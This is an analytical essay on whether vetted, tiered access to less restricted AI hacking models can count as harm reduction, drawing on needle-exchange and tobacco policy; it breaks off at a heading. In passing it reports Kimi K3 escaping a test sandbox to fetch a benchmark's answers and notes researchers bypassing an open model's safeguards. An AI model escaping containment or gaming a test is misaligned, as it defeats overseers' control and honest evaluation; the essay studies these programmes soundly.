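# Whether tiered access to less restricted AI models can be justified as harm reduction

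## What tiered access and harm reduction are

Tiered access means giving users different AI models, or the same model with different safeguards, according to who they are and what they have shown about themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, both run tiered access programmes for computer security. The public versions of their models will usually refuse to write code for breaking into a server, but a security professional who has passed the company's checks can use a version that will write it.

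Harm reduction is the public health approach behind needle exchanges, which give clean syringes to people who inject drugs without first requiring them to stop. Part of AI companies' case for tiered access is similar to the case for needle exchanges, which is that the dangerous activity will go on anyway, so policy should try to reduce the damage it does. The questions here are whether the two cases are similar enough to justify giving out less restricted models, and what a company would have to measure to show that they are.

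### An authorised request that a public model blocks

Suppose a company pays a penetration tester to attack its systems and find weak points before criminals do. The tester discovers that one of the company's servers runs a program with a known flaw. To show that the flaw is dangerous in practice, the tester needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get in. The company has signed a contract that allows this. The tester asks a public AI model for help with the exploit, but the model declines because it can't check the contract and an intruder would word the request the same way.

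OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives nearly this case as an example of what GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model from the summer of 2026, would refuse even after the company had switched off its outer filters. The example is "pentesting production systems", meaning systems in live use.

The block also affects people who are not attacking anything. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the security researcher van de Meer (2026) describes a session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which safeguards stopped the Opus 5.5 model's answer and an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, took over. He had planned no offensive work in that session, and he had hit the same block several times while investigating a bug in the FreeBSD operating system. Citing Anthropic's help pages, he says the filters examine everything the model reads, including files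 and web results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. He still thinks the block is right and writes that he would have been more worried without it.

That is one man's experience, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models, which suggests that others have had similar trouble. The article did not report how much work they lost.

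Developers can block a request in two ways. They can train the model to decline, which is a refusal in the strict sense, or they can add a classifier, a separate program that reads the messages and stops the exchange when the subject is forbidden. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes classifiers that are themselves language models and that screen both the user's messages and the main model's replies. People commonly call both kinds of block refusals, and "reduced refusals", OpenAI's phrase for what its vetted users get, covers both.

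The difference matters to anyone judging a programme, because lifting a classifier may change very little if the trained refusal behind it is still there. OpenAI published figures in August that separate the two. Its staff wrote a set of requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login, and counted how often each version of the model completed them:

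- GPT-5.6 Sol with the usual filters completed 1.5%.
- GPT-5.6 Sol with the filters lifted for vetted users completed 2.0%.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model for security specialists, completed 57.3%.
- GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

So on these requests the filters accounted for half a percentage point and the training for almost everything else. OpenAI chose harder requests, so the result does not show that lifting the filters is useless for milder work such as investigating a break-in. OpenAI says lifting them helps with such work but gives no figure. A completed request may also contain a wrong answer.

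Both mechanisms work poorly for dual-use requests, whose answers are equally useful for legitimate work and for attacks. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to repair the code or from a thief who has obtained it. According to van de Meer, Anthropic's rules separate prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, from high-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a flaw during a test. Almost nobody has a defensive reason for the prohibited uses, and approval does not unlock them. The high-risk dual uses are blocked by default, and the programme exists to unlock them.

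Anthropic handles the dual-use problem for the public by blocking broadly. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". If the wording of a request can't show whether it comes from a security tester or an attacker, the remaining option is to look at the person asking. Vetting means checking an applicant's identity, employer, purpose and system security. A tier is the level of access that a given amount of vetting allows.

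### Harm reduction

A harm reduction policy aims first to reduce the damage a risky activity does, whether or not the activity declines. At a needle exchange, people who inject drugs trade used syringes for sterile ones without having to promise to quit. The staff assume that many clients will inject that day with or without a clean needle. Shared needles spread HIV and hepatitis C, and a sterile one removes that danger, though it does nothing about overdose or addiction. Methadone treatment works on a related principle, replacing heroin with a longer-acting opioid of known strength, taken under medical supervision. The treatment counts as a success if the patient stays alive and out of trouble, even while still dependent on an opioid.

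The corresponding assumption in AI is that capable hacking models will reach attackers whatever any one company does. OpenAI argued in February 2026 that many such models would soon be widely available from different providers, including open-weight models that anyone can download and run. It concluded that defenders should get the strongest tools first. OpenAI did not call this harm reduction, but its argument starts from the same assumption as the needle exchange, that refusing does not make the activity go away.

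A needle exchange serves people who inject drugs, and they bear much of the harm themselves. A programme that gives vetted security staff access to a less restricted model is instead meant to keep dangerous people out. The harm it is meant to reduce falls on third parties, such as the patients of a hospital whose network criminals might otherwise shut down. Third parties would also bear the harm if a dangerous person got hold of an approved account.

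### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic opened its current programme on 6 October 2026. It has three tiers, which differ in how much the safeguards allow. All three give access to the company's most capable models, including Claude Mythos, the family that Anthropic considers its strongest at hacking. The rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants.

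| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, detection, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
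| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, at present longer | None |

Higher tiers require more proof. An individual who wants Defense Access shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the security work. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. It must also attest that staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys, the codes through which software calls the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the login standard will be stricter and long-lived keys will not be allowed.

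For Red Team Access, the organisation must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. It must then show that it attacks systems as part of its professional work. A testing firm needs only one of the following in its own name: a recognised accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams), a recent credit in the CVE list (the public catalogue of known software flaws), or authority to assign entries in that list. A company's in-house team must provide proof of a security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate; the name of the team's lead and its rough headcount; confirmation that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and evidence of skill in the form of certifications, published work or a redacted test report.

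Anthropic can verify only some of this. It prefers evidence it can look up independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually won't be enough. Its console enforces some of the rules on keys and logins by keeping a workspace inactive until it meets them. For background checks and device controls, Anthropic relies on the applicant's word.

The penetration tester in the opening example needs the middle tier. If the tester works for an established firm, the firm applies, and it needs a second approval to test clients' systems because membership by default covers only an organisation's own. Client work usually takes the form of what Anthropic calls a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives finished results without prompting the model or seeing its raw output. A self-employed tester can apply as an individual only for Defense Access,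 which is one tier below the level required for penetration testing. A small firm with no accreditation, FIRST membership or CVE standing of its own must be at least a year old and have at least two testers with offensive certifications. Somebody who works alone and lacks those credentials therefore cannot use the programme for penetration testing, even with a genuine contract.

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as flight operating systems, power grids and the systems banks use to pay one another. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test such systems and list the work they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power company is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic steers most infrastructure operators to the Defense tier. The company reviews every application to the top tier in depth with the US government. The help page does not specify what the government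 contributes or whether it has a veto.

At every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Members can also expect some blocks on work their tier allows, because the company is still tuning the filters.

Members also give up some privacy. Anthropic stores the data of everyone in the programme to look for misuse, and by default its staff review what the automatic systems flag. Organisations that are already exempt from data retention for the company's top models can keep that exemption for internal use. Although some members may resent retention, it matters when judging the programme because a user who gives up on Claude and downloads an open-weight model leaves no such record with anybody.

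### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI calls its security products Daybreak, and the part that relaxes refusals has two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware or checking that a fix works. Red is for authorised attacks and vulnerability research. Anthropic puts its newest models in every tier and varies the safeguards, while OpenAI's system is complicated because its rules differ from model to model.

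| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except inside an organisation with Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
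| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue relaxes refusals only on older models. On the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue members get the same safeguards as the public, so anyone who counts them as having access to a less restricted frontier model will overcount.

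OpenAI's offer is now narrower than the one it announced in August. Blue then lifted the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's frontier models at the time, and OpenAI offered both Blue and Red to approved individuals as well as organisations. By December, individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few have Red as an exception. A lone researcher can therefore get better access from Anthropic, whose Defense tier includes Mythos, than from OpenAI, at least on paper.

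An organisation approved for Red needs separate approval from OpenAI to use GPT-6 Cyber. It must also pass a check of its security setup, and it can call the model through OpenAI's programming interface only from network addresses OpenAI has listed. For Daybreak in general, OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security for others. Buying a contract does not guarantee admission.

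Reduced refusals are off by default even for approved users, who have to turn them on for each request. This keeps a careless employee from working in the permissive mode all day without noticing. OpenAI bars members from passing the access on to customers or building it into products, and sends firms that want to do so to a separate partner programme. Its abuse policy covers dual-use activity that exceeds a member's authorisation, as well as openly malicious work. As with Anthropic, some blocks remain after approval, even at the Red tier.

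### How the programmes came about

Anthropic says explicitly that its security programme adjusts only the cyber safeguards and that those for biological research stay in force in every tier. However, its exemptions for vetted users began with biological research.

In May 2025 Anthropic added classifiers to a new model to stop people from using it to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its tests before release concentrated on biology. Such classifiers also hinder legitimate scientists, so Anthropic let some customers use the model without the real-time classifiers if their work required it. Staff first checked manually that each organisation was genuine, followed Anthropic's policies and handled information securely.

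Anthropic also considered the risk that an attacker might get approved under false pretences or steal a legitimate customer's key. The company judged both unlikely, because it monitored trusted customers' usage and paid outside firms to look for leaked keys on black markets. It gave no numbers to support that judgement.

The standard Anthropic set itself at the time was stricter than harm reduction. Its scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs, required the controls on trusted users to "provide equivalent levels of assurance" to the ones they replaced. Under that standard, an exemption should add no risk. Harm reduction, as in a needle exchange, allows some added risk in one place if it prevents more harm in another. A company that defends an exemption as harm reduction therefore has to show the harm it prevents as well as the controls.

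Tiered access spread to cybersecurity in 2026. On 5 February, OpenAI launched a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The pilot required identity checks for riskier work, offered more permissive models by invitation only, and included $10 million in credits for defenders. OpenAI said it did this because restrictions against misuse had long caused friction for people acting in good faith.

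In April, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding vulnerabilities for general release and gave it only to a selected group, under the name Project Glasswing. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the group began with about 50 participants, including Microsoft and Google, and the June additions included companies in power, water and healthcare. A separate programme, the original Cyber Verification Program, offered vetted professionals reduced safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In June, Anthropic wrote that it still could not release Mythos-class models to everybody because doing so would take safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

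OpenAI launched Daybreak in May. CyberScoop described three levels of access at the time: GPT-5.5 for general use, the same model with relaxed safeguards for verified defenders, and a more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks.

The US government then controlled who had access for a few weeks. Early in June, Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of the Mythos technology that passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to the older Opus 4.8. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from both models because it was concerned that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

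Two weeks later the Commerce Department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) quotes that phrase from the department's letter. Fortune (2026) put the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The public version, which had more safeguards, remained unavailable. On the same day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the administration, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

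Both June releases went to select groups, but only the Mythos 5 release gave its group a less restricted model. GPT-5.6 Sol's 20 customers got the model early, with stronger safeguards than before, and nothing in the arrangement made it refuse less. Only the Mythos 5 release therefore raises the question of harm reduction in full.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected to the administration's choosing companies one by one. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said in a statement (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, disputed the factual basis for keeping Fable offline. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risk that other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, did not already pose. If he was right, keeping Fable offline protected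 nobody, since an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Stamos was discussing Fable 5 with its safeguards on, so his point does not necessarily apply to Mythos 5.

In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into Blue and Red and released GPT-5.6-Cyber, days after delaying Astra, a stronger model that had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests. In October Anthropic expanded Glasswing and merged it with the older verification programme. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that existing Glasswing members, who had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities by July, would move into the Specialized tier. The change was larger for smaller teams, because an individual with a photo ID and a plausible account of their security work could now apply for a model that only about 50 organisations had been allowed to use in April.

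The latest addition is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as built to find and confirm exploitable flaws, and trained to stay within the scope the researcher sets. That training addresses a danger that vetting users does not, which is that a permissive model may attack something outside the legitimate task a trustworthy user gave it.

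## Stating the claim so that evidence can test it

Companies justify these programmes by arguing that capable hacking models will spread anyway, so defenders should have them first. As it stands, no evidence about a programme's results could count against that argument, because it includes no threshold for how much extra misuse would make the programme a mistake. Drug researchers had a similar problem in the 1990s, when people used "harm reduction" to describe many different policies, and some researchers proposed tests for when the term applied.

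### Lenton and Single's criteria

Lenton and Single (1998), in *The definition of harm reduction*, set three criteria for calling a policy harm reduction:

1. Its primary goal is to reduce harm, as opposed to drug use itself.
2. It includes ways to reduce harm for people who go on using drugs.
3. It includes ways to show that, "on the balance of probabilities", it is likely to bring a net reduction in drug-related harm.

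The last criterion is the hardest to meet. "Net" means after subtracting any new harm the policy causes. The balance of probabilities, the standard of proof in civil courts, means more likely than not.

The 1998 test is fairly lenient. In *Clarifying 'harm reduction'?*, Lenton and Midford (1996) wanted a direct demonstration, against broadly agreed criteria, that net harm had fallen, and they ruled out inferring this from changes in other indices. A count of vulnerabilities found is such an index, so a company couldn't rely on it under the 1996 test. It could under the 1998 test, provided it also had good grounds for thinking that finding those vulnerabilities probably prevented attacks.

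Under the 1998 wording, however, a programme can pass even if it increases harm on average. Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of preventing $10 million in losses and a 40% chance of adding $50 million. It passes because a net reduction is more likely than not, but on average it adds $14 million in losses (0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 10). Applying the criterion to expected harm, which weights each outcome by its probability, is safer. The two readings differ most when the bad outcome is unlikely but enormous, as with catastrophic misuse.

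### Harm per use and amount of use

A policy can make each use of a drug safer and still increase the harm in total. MacCoun (1996), in *Psychology of Harm Reduction*, treated lowering the average harm per use and lowering total harm as separate policies, and warned that some harm reduction measures might raise the total. The relation between the two is a multiplication:

Total harm = average harm per use × amount of use

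Marlatt (1996), in *Harm Reduction*, quotes a public health working group that used the same formula to argue that drug policy had focused on the amount of use and neglected the harm per use.

Suppose a measure cuts the average harm per use by 40%. If use then rises by 50%, total harm is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.90 times its previous level, a 10% fall. If use rises by 80%, total harm is 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08 times its previous level, an 8% rise. Total harm stays the same if use rises by two-thirds.

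Use may rise because the activity has become safer. The Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001), a chapter in a report on tobacco, illustrates this with cars. Most of the research it reviews found that people speed more in safer cars, but that fewer people die overall. One of the studies, by Chirinko and Harper, found that air bags cut deaths by 13.8% to 26.1%, while deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car rose. Similarly, a security team with an approved model might test more systems or leave an attacking agent running unattended for longer. If something went wrong, the victims could be customers of the company being tested, who had no say in the test.

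MacCoun's formula fits AI models less well than it fits drugs. Injecting heroin carries some risk every time, so an average harm per injection is informative. Most requests to a security model harm nobody, some prevent harm, and a very few could do great damage. The average therefore depends heavily on how many harmless users are in the programme. Suppose members misuse the model in 10 of 10,000 requests. If the company then admits many more people and counts 15 misuses in 30,000 requests, the misuse rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, but the number of misuses rises by 50%. Evaluations of a programme should therefore include the totals as well as the rate.

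### Substitution, protection and visibility

The harm reduction case for tiered access combines three arguments, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the other two.

The substitution argument is the closest to the argument for needle exchange. According to this argument, professionals whom a public model refuses will do the work anyway, with tools that nobody monitors. Such tools exist. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. If the argument is right, refused professionals should turn to open-weight models in noticeable numbers and use them less after a company admits them to a less restricted tier. The argument fails if they mostly do the work by hand, switch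 to another monitored commercial model, or keep using open-weight models as much after approval.

The claim also fails if switching does no harm, which is where the comparison with needles is weakest. A used needle can infect the person who injects with it, but an honest tester harms nobody by downloading an open-weight model. The client may be better off, because the tester can run the model privately without sending data to its developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, lists this among the benefits of open weights.

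To count the switch as harm, a company must name damage that its own model would have avoided. One candidate is damage caused by a model going beyond its task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a test sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) to find a benchmark's answers online. If OpenAI trains GPT-6 Cyber to stay within scope more effectively than open-weight developers train their models, moving testers to GPT-6 Cyber prevents some accidents. That effect would be worth measuring, but it is a much narrower claim than the one about needles.

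According to the protection argument, admitted users prevent harm to other people, mainly by getting flaws fixed before attackers exploit them. This doesn't depend on what refused users do. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument on Anthropic's behalf, saying that Project Glasswing let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious actors had similarly capable models. If this protected people, systems whose flaws Glasswing members found should suffer fewer or less damaging attacks than comparable systems. The argument fails if there is no such difference, if the owners never installed the fixes, or if members could have found the same flaws with the public model.

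Publishing a security fix can also help attackers until users install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page listing the research group's work, summarises an October report on fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working exploits that needed one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. A programme that produces fixes faster than people install them could therefore increase attacks in the short run.

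The visibility argument is that a company that knows who its users are can watch how they use the model, warn them, help them improve their own security and cut them off. AISI points out that developers who release open weights permanently lose the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. If the visibility argument is right, a company should catch misuse by members earlier than anyone would have caught it elsewhere, and early enough to limit the damage. A company could test this by having its own staff pose as members and misuse the model. If the monitoring missed them, the argument would be much weaker.

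The harm-reduction argument would also be in doubt if dangerous people never applied for access. A criminal who can download a capable model has little reason to prove their identity to a company. The argument is weaker for organisations that keep their exemption from Anthropic's data retention, because Anthropic has fewer records to review later.

The arguments apply to different people. The substitution argument doesn't apply to a bank whose rules forbid open-weight models, since its staff wouldn't have switched to one, but the bank's work might protect millions of customers. A freelance researcher who checks minor programs might have switched, yet protect few people.

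### Net harm in four terms

To weigh the arguments together, a company can add up the harm a programme causes and subtract the harm it prevents:

Net harm = misuse by admitted users + leakage − harm prevented by their work − harm avoided through less substitution

If the result is below zero, the programme reduces harm. Misuse by admitted users here includes both deliberate attacks by members and damage their models do by accident. Leakage covers harm by people the company never approved, such as a thief with a stolen key or a member's friend with a finished exploit. Visibility has no separate term because, if it works, it reduces misuse and leakage.

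Each term is the difference between what happens with the programme and what would have happened without it. Misuse therefore includes only the damage that dishonest members would not have done without the model, so an attack they would have carried out just as well with another tool adds nothing. Likewise, protection should include only the flaws that members would otherwise have missed or found too late. If a tester switches from an open-weight model to Claude and finds more flaws as a result, the additional flaws should count as harm prevented and not again as reduced substitution.

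The essay *Setting goals for drug policy* recommends minimising the total harm from drug production, distribution, consumption and control, so it treats enforcement as one source of harm. The AI equivalent is defensive work that a refusal prevents, such as van de Meer's interrupted work on a FreeBSD bug. The four terms include this under harm prevented, because the programme lets the work go ahead. They leave out the harms of vetting itself, including the loss of privacy. The Institute of Medicine counts the expense of regulation and the intrusiveness of the state as harms, so a full account would also count the ID checks and stored data.

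### What the programme is compared with

Whether the programme adds or reduces net harm depends on the comparator, the situation we compare it with. The figures below are invented and show expected losses in millions of dollars a year. All three columns describe the same programme, and a plus sign means it adds harm relative to the comparator.

| | Refusing everyone, with nothing comparable elsewhere | Relaxing for everyone | Leaving users to a good open-weight model |
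|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by admitted users | +8 | 0 | +2 |
| Leakage and other misuse by outsiders | +6 | −34 | +1.5 |
| Harm prevented by defensive work | −10 | +12 | −2.5 |
| Harm avoided through less substitution | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Net harm | +3 | −20 | −3 |

The invented programme does net harm compared with refusing everyone, because misuse and leakage outweigh the protection. It looks much better compared with relaxing restrictions for everyone. Members would have had the same access either way, but outsiders would have done $40 million of damage with an unrestricted model, compared with $6 million through leaks. But vetting keeps out some honest defenders, who would have prevented another $12 million in losses, and leaves some of them using unmonitored tools.

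In the last column, an open-weight model is nearly as good as the company's own. Attackers and defenders could both have done most of their work with it, so misuse, leakage and protection all shrink by three-quarters. Because they shrink in the same proportion, misuse and leakage still outweigh protection, by $1 million before substitution is counted. Net harm turns negative only because more professionals would have switched and the example assumes that their switching does damage.

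A hospital may forbid its staff to install a Chinese open-weight model, while a criminal gang has no such rule. A larger share of the misuse than of the protection would then happen even without the programme, which favours the programme.

Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that open models had made the restrictions on Anthropic's strongest model pointless. That is true only if open models are about as good at hacking as the tiered models, and by the available measurements open models are some months behind.

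Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones on an index of general ability. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored as high. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. He notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case their actual lead is longer.

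For security programmes, the lag in hacking ability matters more, and it appears to be longer than Kimi's. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's July tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

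A model that lags by six months can still be much less capable. UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, jointly tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a test of exploit writing, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

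So the open-weight comparator is clearly weaker than the best models in the tiers, but has almost nothing to stop misuse. Z.ai had said it would reserve GLM-5.3's most sensitive functions for verified users. After the release, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI does not, and it had already found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2.

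AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, so the protection argument depends on what they fix before open-weight models catch up. If a member finds a flaw in January that an open-weight model could find in July, the early discovery protects only users who install the fix by July. Each new closed model starts another preparation period, so the benefit can continue, but only for flaws that the older model missed and that people fix in time.

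Open-weight developers can also choose to change the lag. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained with that material solved 90.5%, and the released model solved 81%. Removing the material therefore reduced the gain over Kimi K3 by only about a sixth.

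Constantin adds that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. An attacker who finds Kimi too weak can therefore use DeepSeek, so any programme has to be compared with the best open-weight model anyone has released, however careful other developers are. A judgement about a programme holds only until someone releases a better open-weight model.

### The objection that this is licensing

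A programme could reduce net harm without being harm reduction. Marlatt lists low-threshold access, meaning few conditions for entry, among the approach's central assumptions. He also says that it grew mainly from the bottom up, through advocacy by addicts. Harm Reduction International's *What is Harm Reduction* (2021) adds that many people who use drugs prefer informal and non-clinical ways to reduce their risks. A needle exchange therefore tries to reach the people in most danger and asks little of them.

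Tiered access does the opposite, since its vetting admits the applicants who seem least likely to cause harm. This resembles licensing blasters to handle explosives, or letting doctors prescribe morphine, which nobody may buy freely.

Methadone treatment also has entry conditions, and the Institute of Medicine still uses it as an example of harm reduction, so defenders of the label could cite it as a precedent. However, a methadone clinic checks that patients have the problem it treats, opioid dependence, whereas an AI company screens out applicants who have the problem it wants to prevent.

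A better answer is that the harm falls on different people. A needle exchange that turns away someone at high risk leaves that person in danger, while an AI company that turns away a likely attacker protects everyone else. Copying needle exchange faithfully would mean giving exploit-writing models to criminals, which neither company proposes. This answer is a good defense of the vetting, but it uses the reasoning behind licensing, so anyone who gives it concedes much of the objection.

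The extent to which tiered access counts as harm reduction depends on which argument a company relies on. Lenton and Single require harm reduction to include ways to reduce harm for people who continue the risky activity. Tiered access fails this requirement if the activity is criminal hacking, because it does nothing for the people who continue it. It can meet the requirement if the activity is authorised attack work, which is risky even in honest hands, and a tier moves testers from an uncontrolled model to a better controlled one. The substitution argument, where it holds, is therefore a harm reduction argument in the strict sense. The protection argument is a case for licensing, though a programme that rests on it alone could still be good.

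Refusing everyone else is yet another policy. MacCoun's later article, *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), calls discouraging people from an activity altogether "prevalence reduction" and notes that a government can combine it with harm reduction. A company that refuses the public and relaxes its rules for members combines the two.

The Institute of Medicine distinguishes three meanings of "harm reduction": an aim, a result, and a framework for analysis. Any company can say it aims to reduce harm, but showing that it has done so requires measurement. The framework consists of counting every kind of harm to everyone affected, including harm caused by the controls themselves. It therefore applies to AI almost unchanged, and works as well for a licensing scheme as for a needle exchange.

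Treating tiered access as harm reduction also draws attention to the people the tiers leave out. The staff of a large testing firm have paid tools, colleagues and somebody who checks what software they install. A self-employed tester who can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access still has a contract to fulfil, and can download GLM-5.3 for free. If substitution does harm, much of that harm probably comes from people in that position, and a tier open only to organisations does little to prevent it.

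## What harm reduction programmes have had to show

Congress has written two tests for harm reduction into US law. The first, from 1988, was for needle exchanges that wanted federal money. The second, from 2009, is for tobacco companies that want to advertise a product as less harmful than cigarettes. Both tests cover effects on people outside the programme as well as those in it. Needle exchanges met the first test but still didn't receive federal money. The tobacco test remains in force, and regulators applied it to a new product in June 2026.

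### The needle exchange funding test

The 1988 rule, which is still in the U.S. Code as *Use of funds to supply hypodermic needles or syringes*, barred the use of certain federal health funds to supply needles for injecting illegal drugs. The Surgeon General could lift the ban by determining that a demonstration needle exchange would be "effective in reducing drug abuse" and would also reduce the public's risk of HIV infection. An exchange that halved HIV infections but left drug use unchanged would have failed this test. By Lenton and Single's criteria, it was hardly a test of harm reduction, since it made lower drug use a condition of success.

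Congress relaxed the wording in 1997. *Needle Exchange Programs' Status in US Politics* (Weinmeyer, 2016) describes how the health secretary now had to determine that exchanges prevented the spread of HIV and did "not encourage the use of illegal drugs". Exchanges no longer had to reduce drug use, but they could not increase it.

That second condition requires researchers to prove a negative, but no study can show that an exchange encouraged nobody to inject. A study can show only that any increase was too small for it to detect, and a small study can miss an increase that a larger one would detect. The same problem arises when an AI company reports no evidence of misuse after a short pilot with a few dozen members.

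On 20 April 1998 Donna Shalala, the health secretary, announced that needle exchanges met both conditions. Her department's press release added that the restriction on federal money remained and that communities should pay for exchanges themselves (HHS 1998). Communities in 28 states were already doing so with state, local or private funds.

The ban on federal funding stayed for political reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Decision Against Funding Needle Plan Draws Fire* reported that Shalala was willing to defend funding before Congress, but White House officials doubted they could win and feared that the fight would scare off local programmes. The president's drug policy director, Barry McCaffrey, also objected that exchanges sent the wrong message about drugs, an objection that can't be answered with infection rates. Several weeks later the Senate voted 52 to 46 for an amendment that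 included a ban on federal funds, as *Needle ban could halt some indirect research* reported.

Weinmeyer calls the opposition purely ideological. *Federal funding for syringe exchange in the US* disputes that kind of explanation and argues that the ban lasted so long because of how the AIDS epidemic shifted between populations and regions within a federal system of government. Later events give that view some support. Congress lifted the ban early in Barack Obama's presidency, restored it in the 2012 budget, and repealed most of it in December 2015, after an HIV outbreak in rural Indiana had infected 185 people. Three Republicans from Kentucky and West Virginia led the repeal. Federal money could then pay for staff, vans and rent, but not for needles.

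Roll Call's *Syringe services in limbo under Trump, risking hepatitis C progress* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has since reversed federal policy again, telling grantees not to spend federal money on syringe services because it says they enable drug use. The 1997 wording did not require anyone to release the money once exchanges had passed its test. A company that publishes a test for its own programme would need to say in advance what it will do with the result.

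### Low-tar cigarettes and the tobacco standard

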